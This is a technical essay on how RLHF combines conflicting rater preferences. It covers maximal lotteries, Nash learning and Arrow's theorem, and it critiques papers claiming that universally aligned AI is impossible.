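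Another option is to recalculate the Borda count for each set of available responses. The choice then depends only on how raters rank those responses, but removing a loser can change the winner, as it did in the five-rater example. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, report Sen's observation that Arrow's theorem still holds if we replace the requirement of a transitive ranking with a requirement that a winner still wins when other options are removed. So Arrow's theorem still applies to a developer who wants choices from different sets to be consistent.

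### Letting chance decide

A policy can give different responses to the same prompt, so the developer could choose among probability distributions, or lotteries, instead of single responses. Let M(A, B) be the number of raters who prefer A to B minus the number who prefer B to A. If we draw one response from lottery p and another from lottery q, the expected margin is

sum of p(X) × q(Y) × M(X, Y) over all responses X and Y.

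A maximal lottery is a lottery p whose expected margin against every lottery q is at least zero, so no other lottery beats it on average. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, from the theory of two-player games, guarantees that one always exists.

To find this lottery for the necklace example, let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. We only have to compare the lottery with single responses, because its margin against another lottery is an average of its margins against that lottery's responses. Its expected margin is c − b against A, a − c against B and b − a against C. None of these may be negative, so c ≥ b, a ≥ c and b ≥ a. All three probabilities must therefore be one third, and the resulting lottery ties with each response.

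The same calculation shows why a maximal lottery always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one. In the five-rater example, three raters ranked the responses A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by one vote, so the lottery's expected margin against A is −b − c, which is negative unless b and c are both zero. The lottery therefore picks A every time, although Bradley–Terry training ranked B first.

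When the margins in a cycle differ, the lottery gives the responses different probabilities. In the 23-voter profile from Conitzer and colleagues, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives A 3/11, B 7/11 and C 1/11. C appears only 9% of the time, although it wins the Borda count. If one voter who ranks A just above B swapped them, B would become the Condorcet winner and its probability would rise from 64% to 100%.

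### When lotteries satisfy Arrow's conditions

Brandl and Brandt (2020) asked when a rule for comparing lotteries can satisfy the Pareto condition and Arrow's independence while treating raters alike. They apply independence to sets of responses, so the collective preferences among lotteries over A, B and C may depend only on raters' preferences among those lotteries, not on their views of D.

Brandl and Brandt assume that the collective preferences are continuous and convex and meet a further symmetry condition, but the preferences don't have to be transitive or even free of cycles. Continuity means that a tiny change in the probabilities doesn't overturn a strict preference. Convexity means, for example, that if two lotteries are each better than a third, so is any mixture of the two. Under these assumptions, every set that includes all mixtures of its responses has an unbeaten lottery,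 which is why the veto theorems no longer apply.

Raters' preferences must meet the same conditions, and the rule must handle a wide range of them. With at least four responses, Brandl and Brandt prove that such a rule can exist only if each rater prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give the better response when we draw once from each. If raters have these preferences and there are at least five responses, only one such rule exists. It ranks lottery p above lottery q if a randomly drawn rater is more likely to prefer the response drawn from p than the one drawn from q. The maximal lotteries are those that this rule ranks below no other lottery.

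Under the assumption about raters, the strength of a preference doesn't matter. Suppose a rater finds A slightly better than B and thinks C would be a disaster. The rater would have to prefer a lottery with a 51% chance of A and a 49% chance of C to getting B for certain. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people's choices fit this pattern, but the assumption seems a poor description of how people think about harmful answers.

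It also allows one rater's preferences among lotteries to form a cycle. Take a rater who ranks four responses A, B, C, D, and these three lotteries:

- p always gives C.
- q gives A 40% of the time and D 60%.
- r gives B 60% of the time and D 40%.

The rater prefers p to q and r to p, by 60% to 40% each time. But the rater prefers q to r, because q gives the better response 40% of the time and r 36%. Brandl and Brandt accept such cycles, arguing that transitivity is convenient but not necessary for rational choice.

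If raters instead maximise expected utility, as economists usually assume, the impossibility returns, except for approve-or-reject preferences, where counting approvals works. Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule to satisfy the key demands of Arrow's theorem, but this is true only if raters compare lotteries the way Brandl and Brandt assume.

### Nash learning

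Nash learning, which searches for a policy that no other policy can beat, also targets a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues explain that the match is exact for one prompt with finitely many responses and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. In practice, the policy trains against opponents generated from its own successive versions, and the penalty applies to both players. The penalty makes the solution unique but pulls it towards the starting model. For example, if raters split evenly between two responses, every mixture of the two is a maximal lottery, but the solution with the penalty is the starting model's mixture. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that indifferent raters don't change the target if they choose at random. In their colour cycle, a policy of this kind split its answers evenly, while ordinary RLHF settled on green.

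### The price of a lottery

When majorities form a cycle, users get inconsistent answers. Two people who ask the necklace question would receive different responses two thirds of the time, and one person who asks twice might be told first to buy gold and then that it depends. Such variety may be welcome in poems but is confusing in advice. The developer could draw one response at random for each prompt and always return it, but two of the three raters would prefer a particular other response to the one drawn, and a user who reworded the question might still get a different answer.

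The developer also loses a reusable score. A reward model can score 64 candidates one at a time, whereas comparing every pair takes 2,016 judgments. The pairwise model can be reused too, but it doesn't measure how good a response is on its own, and adding a candidate can change the probabilities of the others.

A lottery can serve raters especially badly if they strongly dislike one of its responses. Suppose we add a cautious response, D, to the necklace example, and each rater values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.9, D at 0.8 and their last choice at −10:

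| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | D | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | D | B |

D loses to each of the others by two to one, so the maximal lottery never selects it. The lottery selects A, B and C a third of the time each, for an average value of −2.7 to every rater. All three raters would be better off with D, so by expected value the lottery violates the Pareto condition. It satisfies Brandl and Brandt's version of the condition only because the raters in their model would prefer a two-thirds chance of something better than D to D itself, however bad the remaining third was. Before running the lottery, the developer could exclude responses that any rater finds intolerable, but couldn't identify them from rankings alone.

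A maximal lottery will choose a compromise that has enough support. If D were every rater's second choice, it would beat each of the others by two to one, and the lottery would always choose it, whereas a random dictatorship never would. But Gibbard's theorem on random rules implies that raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under a maximal lottery, which they can't do under a random dictatorship.

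Halpern and colleagues report that maximal lotteries guarantee as large a share of the best possible average reward as any method can from one comparison per rater, which is the limit given earlier. Nash learning with the drift penalty has the same guarantee relative to policies that drift no further than it does. Maximal lotteries are therefore the best available protection against the worst case, though that protection is weak when raters are very consistent. The theorem also measures rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. If we rescale the values in the last example to fit, the lottery achieves about two thirds of what D would, which makes a very bad answer look like a moderate loss.

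A maximal lottery won't satisfy critics of reward models who want the policy to reflect the spread of opinion. It gives a 51% majority's favourite response every time, as Liu and colleagues' result on mixed answers implies. Halpern and colleagues describe a method from 2025 that fits a small collection of reward models whose combined choices match the raters' win rates. The developer can then draw one of the corresponding policies at random. If 60% of raters preferred A to B, about 60% of the reward models, weighted by their share of the mixture, would score A above B. Each model has a consistent ranking, so the developer keeps reusable scores, but different users can still get conflicting answers.

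## Do these theorems show that universally aligned AI is impossible?

Several papers conclude that they do. Mishra writes that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible", and Habib and colleagues put "Mission Impossible" in their title. Whether they are right depends on what "universally aligned" means. The phrase covers at least three goals:

- Common acceptability: everyone finds every answer the model gives acceptable.
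- Fair aggregation: a fair rule combines everyone's preferences, and the model follows the result.
- A single reward: one reward function represents the preferences of the whole group.

A developer can reach one of these goals and miss the others. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and 51% of raters accept only A while 49% accept only B. No policy is acceptable to everyone. But with two responses, majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions, and a reward model can reproduce the split exactly.

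In the necklace example with the cautious response D added, if each rater can accept anything except their last choice, a policy that always gives D is acceptable to everyone. This is true even though the majorities still form a cycle that no reward function can match, and no rule for four responses meets all of Arrow's conditions.

An impossibility proof for one goal therefore doesn't carry over to another. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed such proofs across the field and found that some are too specific, or rely on hidden assumptions that limit their use. Several of the claims below have the same problem.

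### Mishra's argument from Arrow

Mishra's argument from Arrow's theorem concerns fair aggregation. It has five steps:

1. The raters are representative of the users, and each has a complete and consistent ranking of the model's possible outputs.
2. The developer needs a voting rule to combine these rankings, and different rules can pick different winners.
3. By Arrow's theorem, any rule that satisfies the Pareto condition, Arrow's independence and transitivity has a dictator.
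4. A rule with a dictator doesn't treat raters equally, so it isn't democratic.
5. Therefore "there is no unique voting rule" for training a model democratically.

The last step doesn't follow. Arrow proved that no rule meets all his conditions, not that several rules are equally good. If the developer gives up independence, many rules treat raters equally, including the Borda count and Copeland's rule. None is obviously the best, but that conclusion comes from comparing the rules rather than from Arrow's theorem. Other conditions can single out one rule, as Brandl and Brandt's do for maximal lotteries.

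Mishra illustrates the second step with three outputs:

| Raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 45% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 25% | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The plurality rule, which picks the output with the most first places, selects output 2, with 45% of first places. If Mishra's "simple majority rule" means instant runoff, output 3 drops out, its supporters switch to output 1, and output 1 wins by 55 to 45. Mishra seems to have swapped the two results, reporting output 1 for plurality and output 2 for simple majority rule.

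If "majority rule" means comparing the outputs in pairs, there is no winner, because output 1 beats output 2 by 55 to 45, output 2 beats output 3 by 75 to 25, and output 3 beats output 1 by 70 to 30. The Borda count picks output 2, and so would a reward model that can give each output any score. A maximal lottery would pick output 1 50% of the time, output 2 40% of the time, and output 3 10% of the time. The rules still disagree, so the slip doesn't affect Mishra's point.

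Mishra bases the stronger claim, that universal alignment is impossible, on Sen's liberal paradox, and adds that any model trained with RLHF "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension". This doesn't follow, because Sen's theorem shows only that a rule must fail for some set of preferences, which the users of a particular model may not have. Even if they do, the rule can still respect one person's private choices, as Mishra accepts, so it need not fail every user.

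### Publishing the rule and narrowing the group

One of Mishra's two policy proposals is that developers should publish their voting rules in model cards, the short documents that describe a model's properties. Without this information, an auditor wouldn't know why two developers whose raters hold the same views had produced different models. Mishra would prefer all developers to agree on one rule, but admits that it isn't obvious how they could. In 2023, OpenAI's system cards didn't report a voting rule.

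The case for disclosure is good and doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem. Even if one rule were perfect, users would want to know whether the developer had used it. But developers rarely choose a voting rule by name, so a useful model card would have to describe the loss function, how the developer sampled the responses for comparison, whether it took majority votes before fitting the reward model, and how strongly it optimised the policy, since any of these can change which response wins.

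The other proposal is to build "narrowly aligned" models, each for a specific task or group of users. Arrow's theorem applies even to two people, so a smaller group doesn't escape it. A narrower group still helps because its members are likely to agree more often. Mishra also warns that a model trained to avoid racist speech can't be expected to suit its users on matters that nobody considered in training, such as gender or politics. The warning is sensible, but it concerns gaps in the training data and would apply even if everyone agreed.

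### Groups with no acceptable answer in common

Habib and colleagues' argument is about common acceptability. In their model, each cultural group judges every action in every context as acceptable or unacceptable. A policy is universally aligned if every action it might take is acceptable to every group. They claim that no single policy can achieve this under three assumptions:

- Each group's judgments are consistent.
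- At least two groups disagree about at least one action in some context.
- Every action the policy might take is acceptable to at least one group. They add this to exclude models that satisfy everyone by refusing to answer.

Disagreement about one action isn't enough to rule out universal alignment. Suppose a user asks for a wedding toast. Response A teases the groom about his past, and response B is warm without teasing him. One group accepts both, and the other accepts only B. The groups disagree about A, so all three assumptions hold, but everyone would accept a policy that always gives B.

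The claim becomes true if we assume that in some context no action is acceptable to every group. But that assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion, and its importance depends on how often such contexts arise, which a proof can't show. Such contexts can arise even when no two groups are completely opposed. In the original necklace example, if each rater rejects only their last choice, every pair of raters has an acceptable response in common, but the three together have none.

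The assumption about refusals is also too weak for its purpose. A refusal meets it as long as at least one group finds the refusal acceptable. So if every group would accept a refusal, the model can refuse and still count as universally aligned.

A language model can also write answers that no group proposed. Conitzer and colleagues suggest voting rules that pick several answers at once, which the model could present as a list. This would satisfy people who want their view included, but not those who think it is wrong even to mention the opposing view. An AI agent that has to act has fewer options, because it can't both send an email and not send it.

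Their definition also has the odd consequence that a policy fails if it has any chance of taking an unacceptable action. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible text some tiny probability, so it would fail even with a single group and no disagreement.

### Can a policy fail every group?

Habib and colleagues also claim that aggregation can produce a policy that is misaligned with every group. Suppose there are N groups and N actions, and each group accepts only one action, which no other group accepts. They say the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that an algorithm that maximises fairness or welfare will take each action with probability 1/N. Every group would then sometimes get an action it finds unacceptable.

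The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't imply this. It covers rules that don't use chance, and it concerns whether people can gain by misreporting, not which policy maximises welfare. If welfare means the average acceptance across groups, every mixture of the N actions scores 1/N, including the policy that always takes the first group's action, which suits that group perfectly.

The uniform policy does follow from other goals. Each group's acceptance equals the probability of its own action, so a developer who wants to make the worst-off group as well off as possible has to make all the probabilities equal. A random dictatorship with equal odds gives the same result and is strategyproof. Habib and colleagues could defend the uniform policy in either way, but the developer would then be choosing it for fairness or to encourage honest reporting, not because a theorem requires it.

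A softer version lets each group score actions from 0 to 1 and counts a group as satisfied if its average score reaches a threshold t. Suppose each group gives its favourite action 1 and every other action s, where s is below t. The uniform policy gives each group an average of s + (1 − s)/N, so it satisfies no group once

N > (1 − s) / (t − s).

With s at 0.2 and t at 0.5, the uniform policy fails everyone if there are three or more groups.

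The same calculation gives a sound result about all policies. To satisfy a group, a policy must take that group's favourite action with probability at least (t − s)/(1 − s), which is 0.375 in this example. Probabilities can't add up to more than one, so no policy can satisfy more than two such groups. Some policies do satisfy two, so a policy need not fail every group. The result also assumes that no compromise action exists, since a single action that every group scored at 0.5 or more would satisfy them all.

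Habib and colleagues add that one group with a sharp preference is enough to make universal alignment impossible. This is wrong whenever the other groups can accept that group's favourite.

A later version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a more cautious abstract. In it, Habib and colleagues still claim that no single policy can satisfy all groups, but they no longer call this "a structural limitation of the universal-alignment objective itself".

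Their practical advice is better than their proofs. They recommend collecting approvals and vetoes instead of forcing raters to choose a winner, and testing what models do when no answer is acceptable to everyone. A rater who prefers A to B may find both acceptable or neither, so ordinary comparisons can't show how often raters have no acceptable answer in common. Approval data could show this, which would test the assumption their argument depends on.

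### One reward for several groups

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) claims that a single reward can't align a model with diverse preferences. The argument starts from the fact that pooling feedback averages the groups' win rates. Suppose 80% of the feedback comes from a group that prefers A to B 90% of the time, and 20% comes from a group that prefers A only 10% of the time. The pooled rate is 74%, which is 16 points below the majority's rate and 64 points above the minority's.

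They then compare the policy trained on the pooled reward with the policy that would be best for one group alone. For a group that supplies a share w of the feedback, they prove a bound of the form

loss to the group ≥ constant × d × (1 − w).

Here d measures how unusual the group is. With two groups, it is the distance between their preferences. With more, it is how much further this group is from some other group than any of the rest are. The loss is therefore largest for small groups with unusual preferences. (The last step of the proof should square d × (1 − w) but doesn't, so the published bound is too high. The corrected bound is smaller but still positive.)

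This is a real drawback, but it isn't specific to using a single reward. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, each group has exactly one best policy. If two groups have different best policies, any single model serves at least one of them worse than its own model would. The same is true of a maximal lottery, a random dictatorship, and the remedy that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, since each produces one model for everyone.

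The remedy has two stages. The first fits several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, refits each model on its own raters, and repeats. The second trains the policy, at each step, on the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. Identifying that group requires a common scale for the groups' rewards, which comparisons of responses don't provide, so the developer has to set one by some other means.

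In their first experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. In the simulated feedback, 80% favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority. Their new method produced reviews that were both positive and short. So one model could serve both groups, and the failure came from combining their feedback into a single reward. This was an easy case, because each group cared little about what the other wanted.

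They also used a model with seven billion parameters to test groups that wanted opposite things, with GPT-4 simulating the users. One group wanted answers a primary-school pupil could understand, and the other wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. With equal numbers of users, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, worse than chance.

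The policy trained on the ten-to-one mix beat the starting model 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The new method scored 57.5% and 60%. The test used only 50 prompts, so chance could explain part of the difference. Beating the starting model is also a weak test, since an answer can be better than the starting model's for both groups without being what either wanted.

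### Claims that don't depend on voting

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not use objective functions in the strict sense. Eckersley doesn't rely on Arrow's theorem, and writes that its constraints "may not apply to AI systems". The argument comes instead from population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The simplest of its theorems, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four conditions that many people find hard to reject:

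1. Some population P, whose members all have excellent lives, is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
2. If everyone in P becomes slightly better off and we add many people whose lives are just worth living, the result, Q, is no worse than P.
3. If we add enough people, an equal population of the same size as Q is at least as good as Q, even if all its lives are barely worth living. Call it R.
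4. If everyone in R becomes slightly better off, but their lives are still barely worth living, the result, S, is better than R.

So S is better than P, but by the first condition P is at least as good as S. No objective function can rank these populations and satisfy all four conditions.

The contradiction arises within a single person's values, so it would remain even if every rater agreed or each user had a separate model. It matters for systems that allocate medical resources, for example, but people rarely ask chatbots to make comparisons of this kind.

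Eckersley's remedy is an objective that leaves some comparisons undecided. In any such cycle, including the necklace cycle, at least two comparisons must stay undecided, because if only one were undecided, the others would settle it. The system still has to act. Eckersley lists options such as doing nothing, asking a human or choosing at random, and says none is ideal.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin is right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. This argument depends on a philosophical position, not a theorem. Even if the position is correct, a model that favours either of two incomparable values may be giving an acceptable answer. Its reward function would still misrepresent people's values, because it would rank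 options that they don't rank.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) make a different kind of claim, about computation. In *Position*, they describe a "trilemma" in which no RLHF system can at once be representative of diverse values, practical to train, and robust to attacks or changing conditions. They argue that making a system very representative and very robust for a global population would take a number of operations that grows exponentially with the complexity of the context. They state the trilemma informally, without a full proof, and acknowledge that their worst-case reasoning may overstate the computation needed.

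Their definitions also don't match the claim. They call a policy representative if the developer's estimate of its average value to people is close to the true average. A policy that everyone hates would therefore count as representative if the developer accurately estimated how little people value it. If values range from 0 to 1, a random sample of about 10,000 people is enough to estimate one policy's average value to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the population is.

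The definition of robustness depends on a minimum acceptable value. If that minimum is low enough, a model that always gives the same refusal could meet all three requirements, so Sahoo and colleagues need a further condition that the policy must be good for people. They also warn that developers could use impossibility results to excuse biased systems, and say that current systems can improve a lot before reaching any theoretical limit.

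*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) states that fairly aligning a single system with many stakeholders is "impossible as such". It leaves the argument to Henselmans and colleagues (2026) and cites Qiu's theorem for related limits on democratic representation. Qiu's theorem excludes only rules that meet particular conditions, so it can't support such a broad claim by itself.

According to King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, a paper in *PNAS Nexus* argues that perfect, guaranteed alignment is impossible because a sufficiently powerful AI system will behave in ways that nobody predicted. That argument doesn't involve combining preferences, so it would apply even to a model with only one user.

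### Good compromises may still exist

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can satisfy all of its conditions at once. It doesn't show that every rule gives bad results, or even that any particular rule often does. A response that 90% of raters are happy with and the rest can tolerate is a good compromise, even if the rule that chose it violates independence for some other set of rankings. Halpern and colleagues describe alignment as a search for fair principles for taking account of people's different values, and that search can succeed without finding a perfect rule.

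*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) criticises RLHF as currently practised for smoothing over legitimate differences, but says developers could in principle design aggregation to preserve disagreement or represent minorities.

Reddy's *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values* describes a related reply by Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit, who argue that Arrow's theorem is no reason to give up on aligning AI with society as a whole. A model could follow preferences on which there is broad agreement, such as avoiding loss of life and harmful discrimination, and respect fundamental rights where people disagree. A developer could make "broad agreement" precise with the supermajority rule described earlier, but that rule would leave many pairs of responses without a collective ranking.

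Reddy objects that, by Sen's theorem, respecting several people's rights can conflict with unanimous preferences. But if the model applies rights only where people disagree, unanimous preferences take priority over rights. The proposal is therefore consistent on this point, though it sometimes overrides a personal choice.

Mishra's best answer is that someone still has to decide which condition to give up. People who disagree about responses may also disagree about voting rules, especially once they know which rule favours them, and they would need another rule to settle that. This is a good reason to choose the rule openly and before anyone knows the results. But the choice is still possible, since countries with very different electoral systems have all made it.

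### Is independence worth keeping?

Many social choice theorists would give up Arrow's independence condition before any of the others, a lesson Conitzer and colleagues draw from the research that followed his theorem. Critics usually object that the condition excludes relevant information, as the earlier defence of the Borda count did. If fairness doesn't require independence, a rule that violates independence may still be fair, and Arrow's theorem doesn't show that fair aggregation is impossible.

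Those who claim impossibility can reply that giving up independence gives power to the developer. As the five-rater example showed, the winner can then depend on the developer's sample of responses, which nobody votes on. This strengthens Mishra's case for disclosure, because outsiders can't check for such effects without knowing how the developer chose the responses.

Rejecting independence also leaves other problems unsolved. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and Sen's theorem don't assume independence, so raters may still gain by misreporting, and unanimous preferences may still conflict with personal choices. Rejecting it doesn't help when no answer is acceptable to every group, either.

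### When disagreement is error

Arrow's theorem is much less of a problem when raters disagree because some of them are wrong about the facts. Conitzer and colleagues cite research on voting about questions of fact, which suggests that input from many people tends to make answers more accurate. For example, if 101 raters independently choose between two answers and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

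In such cases, independence isn't desirable. If responses differ in true quality and raters judge them with random errors, comparisons of A and B with C provide evidence about which of A and B is better, and independence would require ignoring that evidence. The Bradley–Terry model makes sense here because it is meant to estimate the true scores, not to settle a conflict.

Habib and colleagues answer that moral disagreement is often principled, so collecting more labels won't resolve it. Zhang and colleagues found that errors played a part in only a minority of disagreements, which partly supports this view. But many of the other disagreements were about length or ambiguous prompts rather than deep moral conflicts. Longer and shorter answers can often both be acceptable, and a model can ask what an ambiguous prompt means.

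Even on questions of fact, the calculation for 101 raters assumes that their errors are independent. If most raters make the same mistake, perhaps because a false answer sounds confident or flatters the user, adding more raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.
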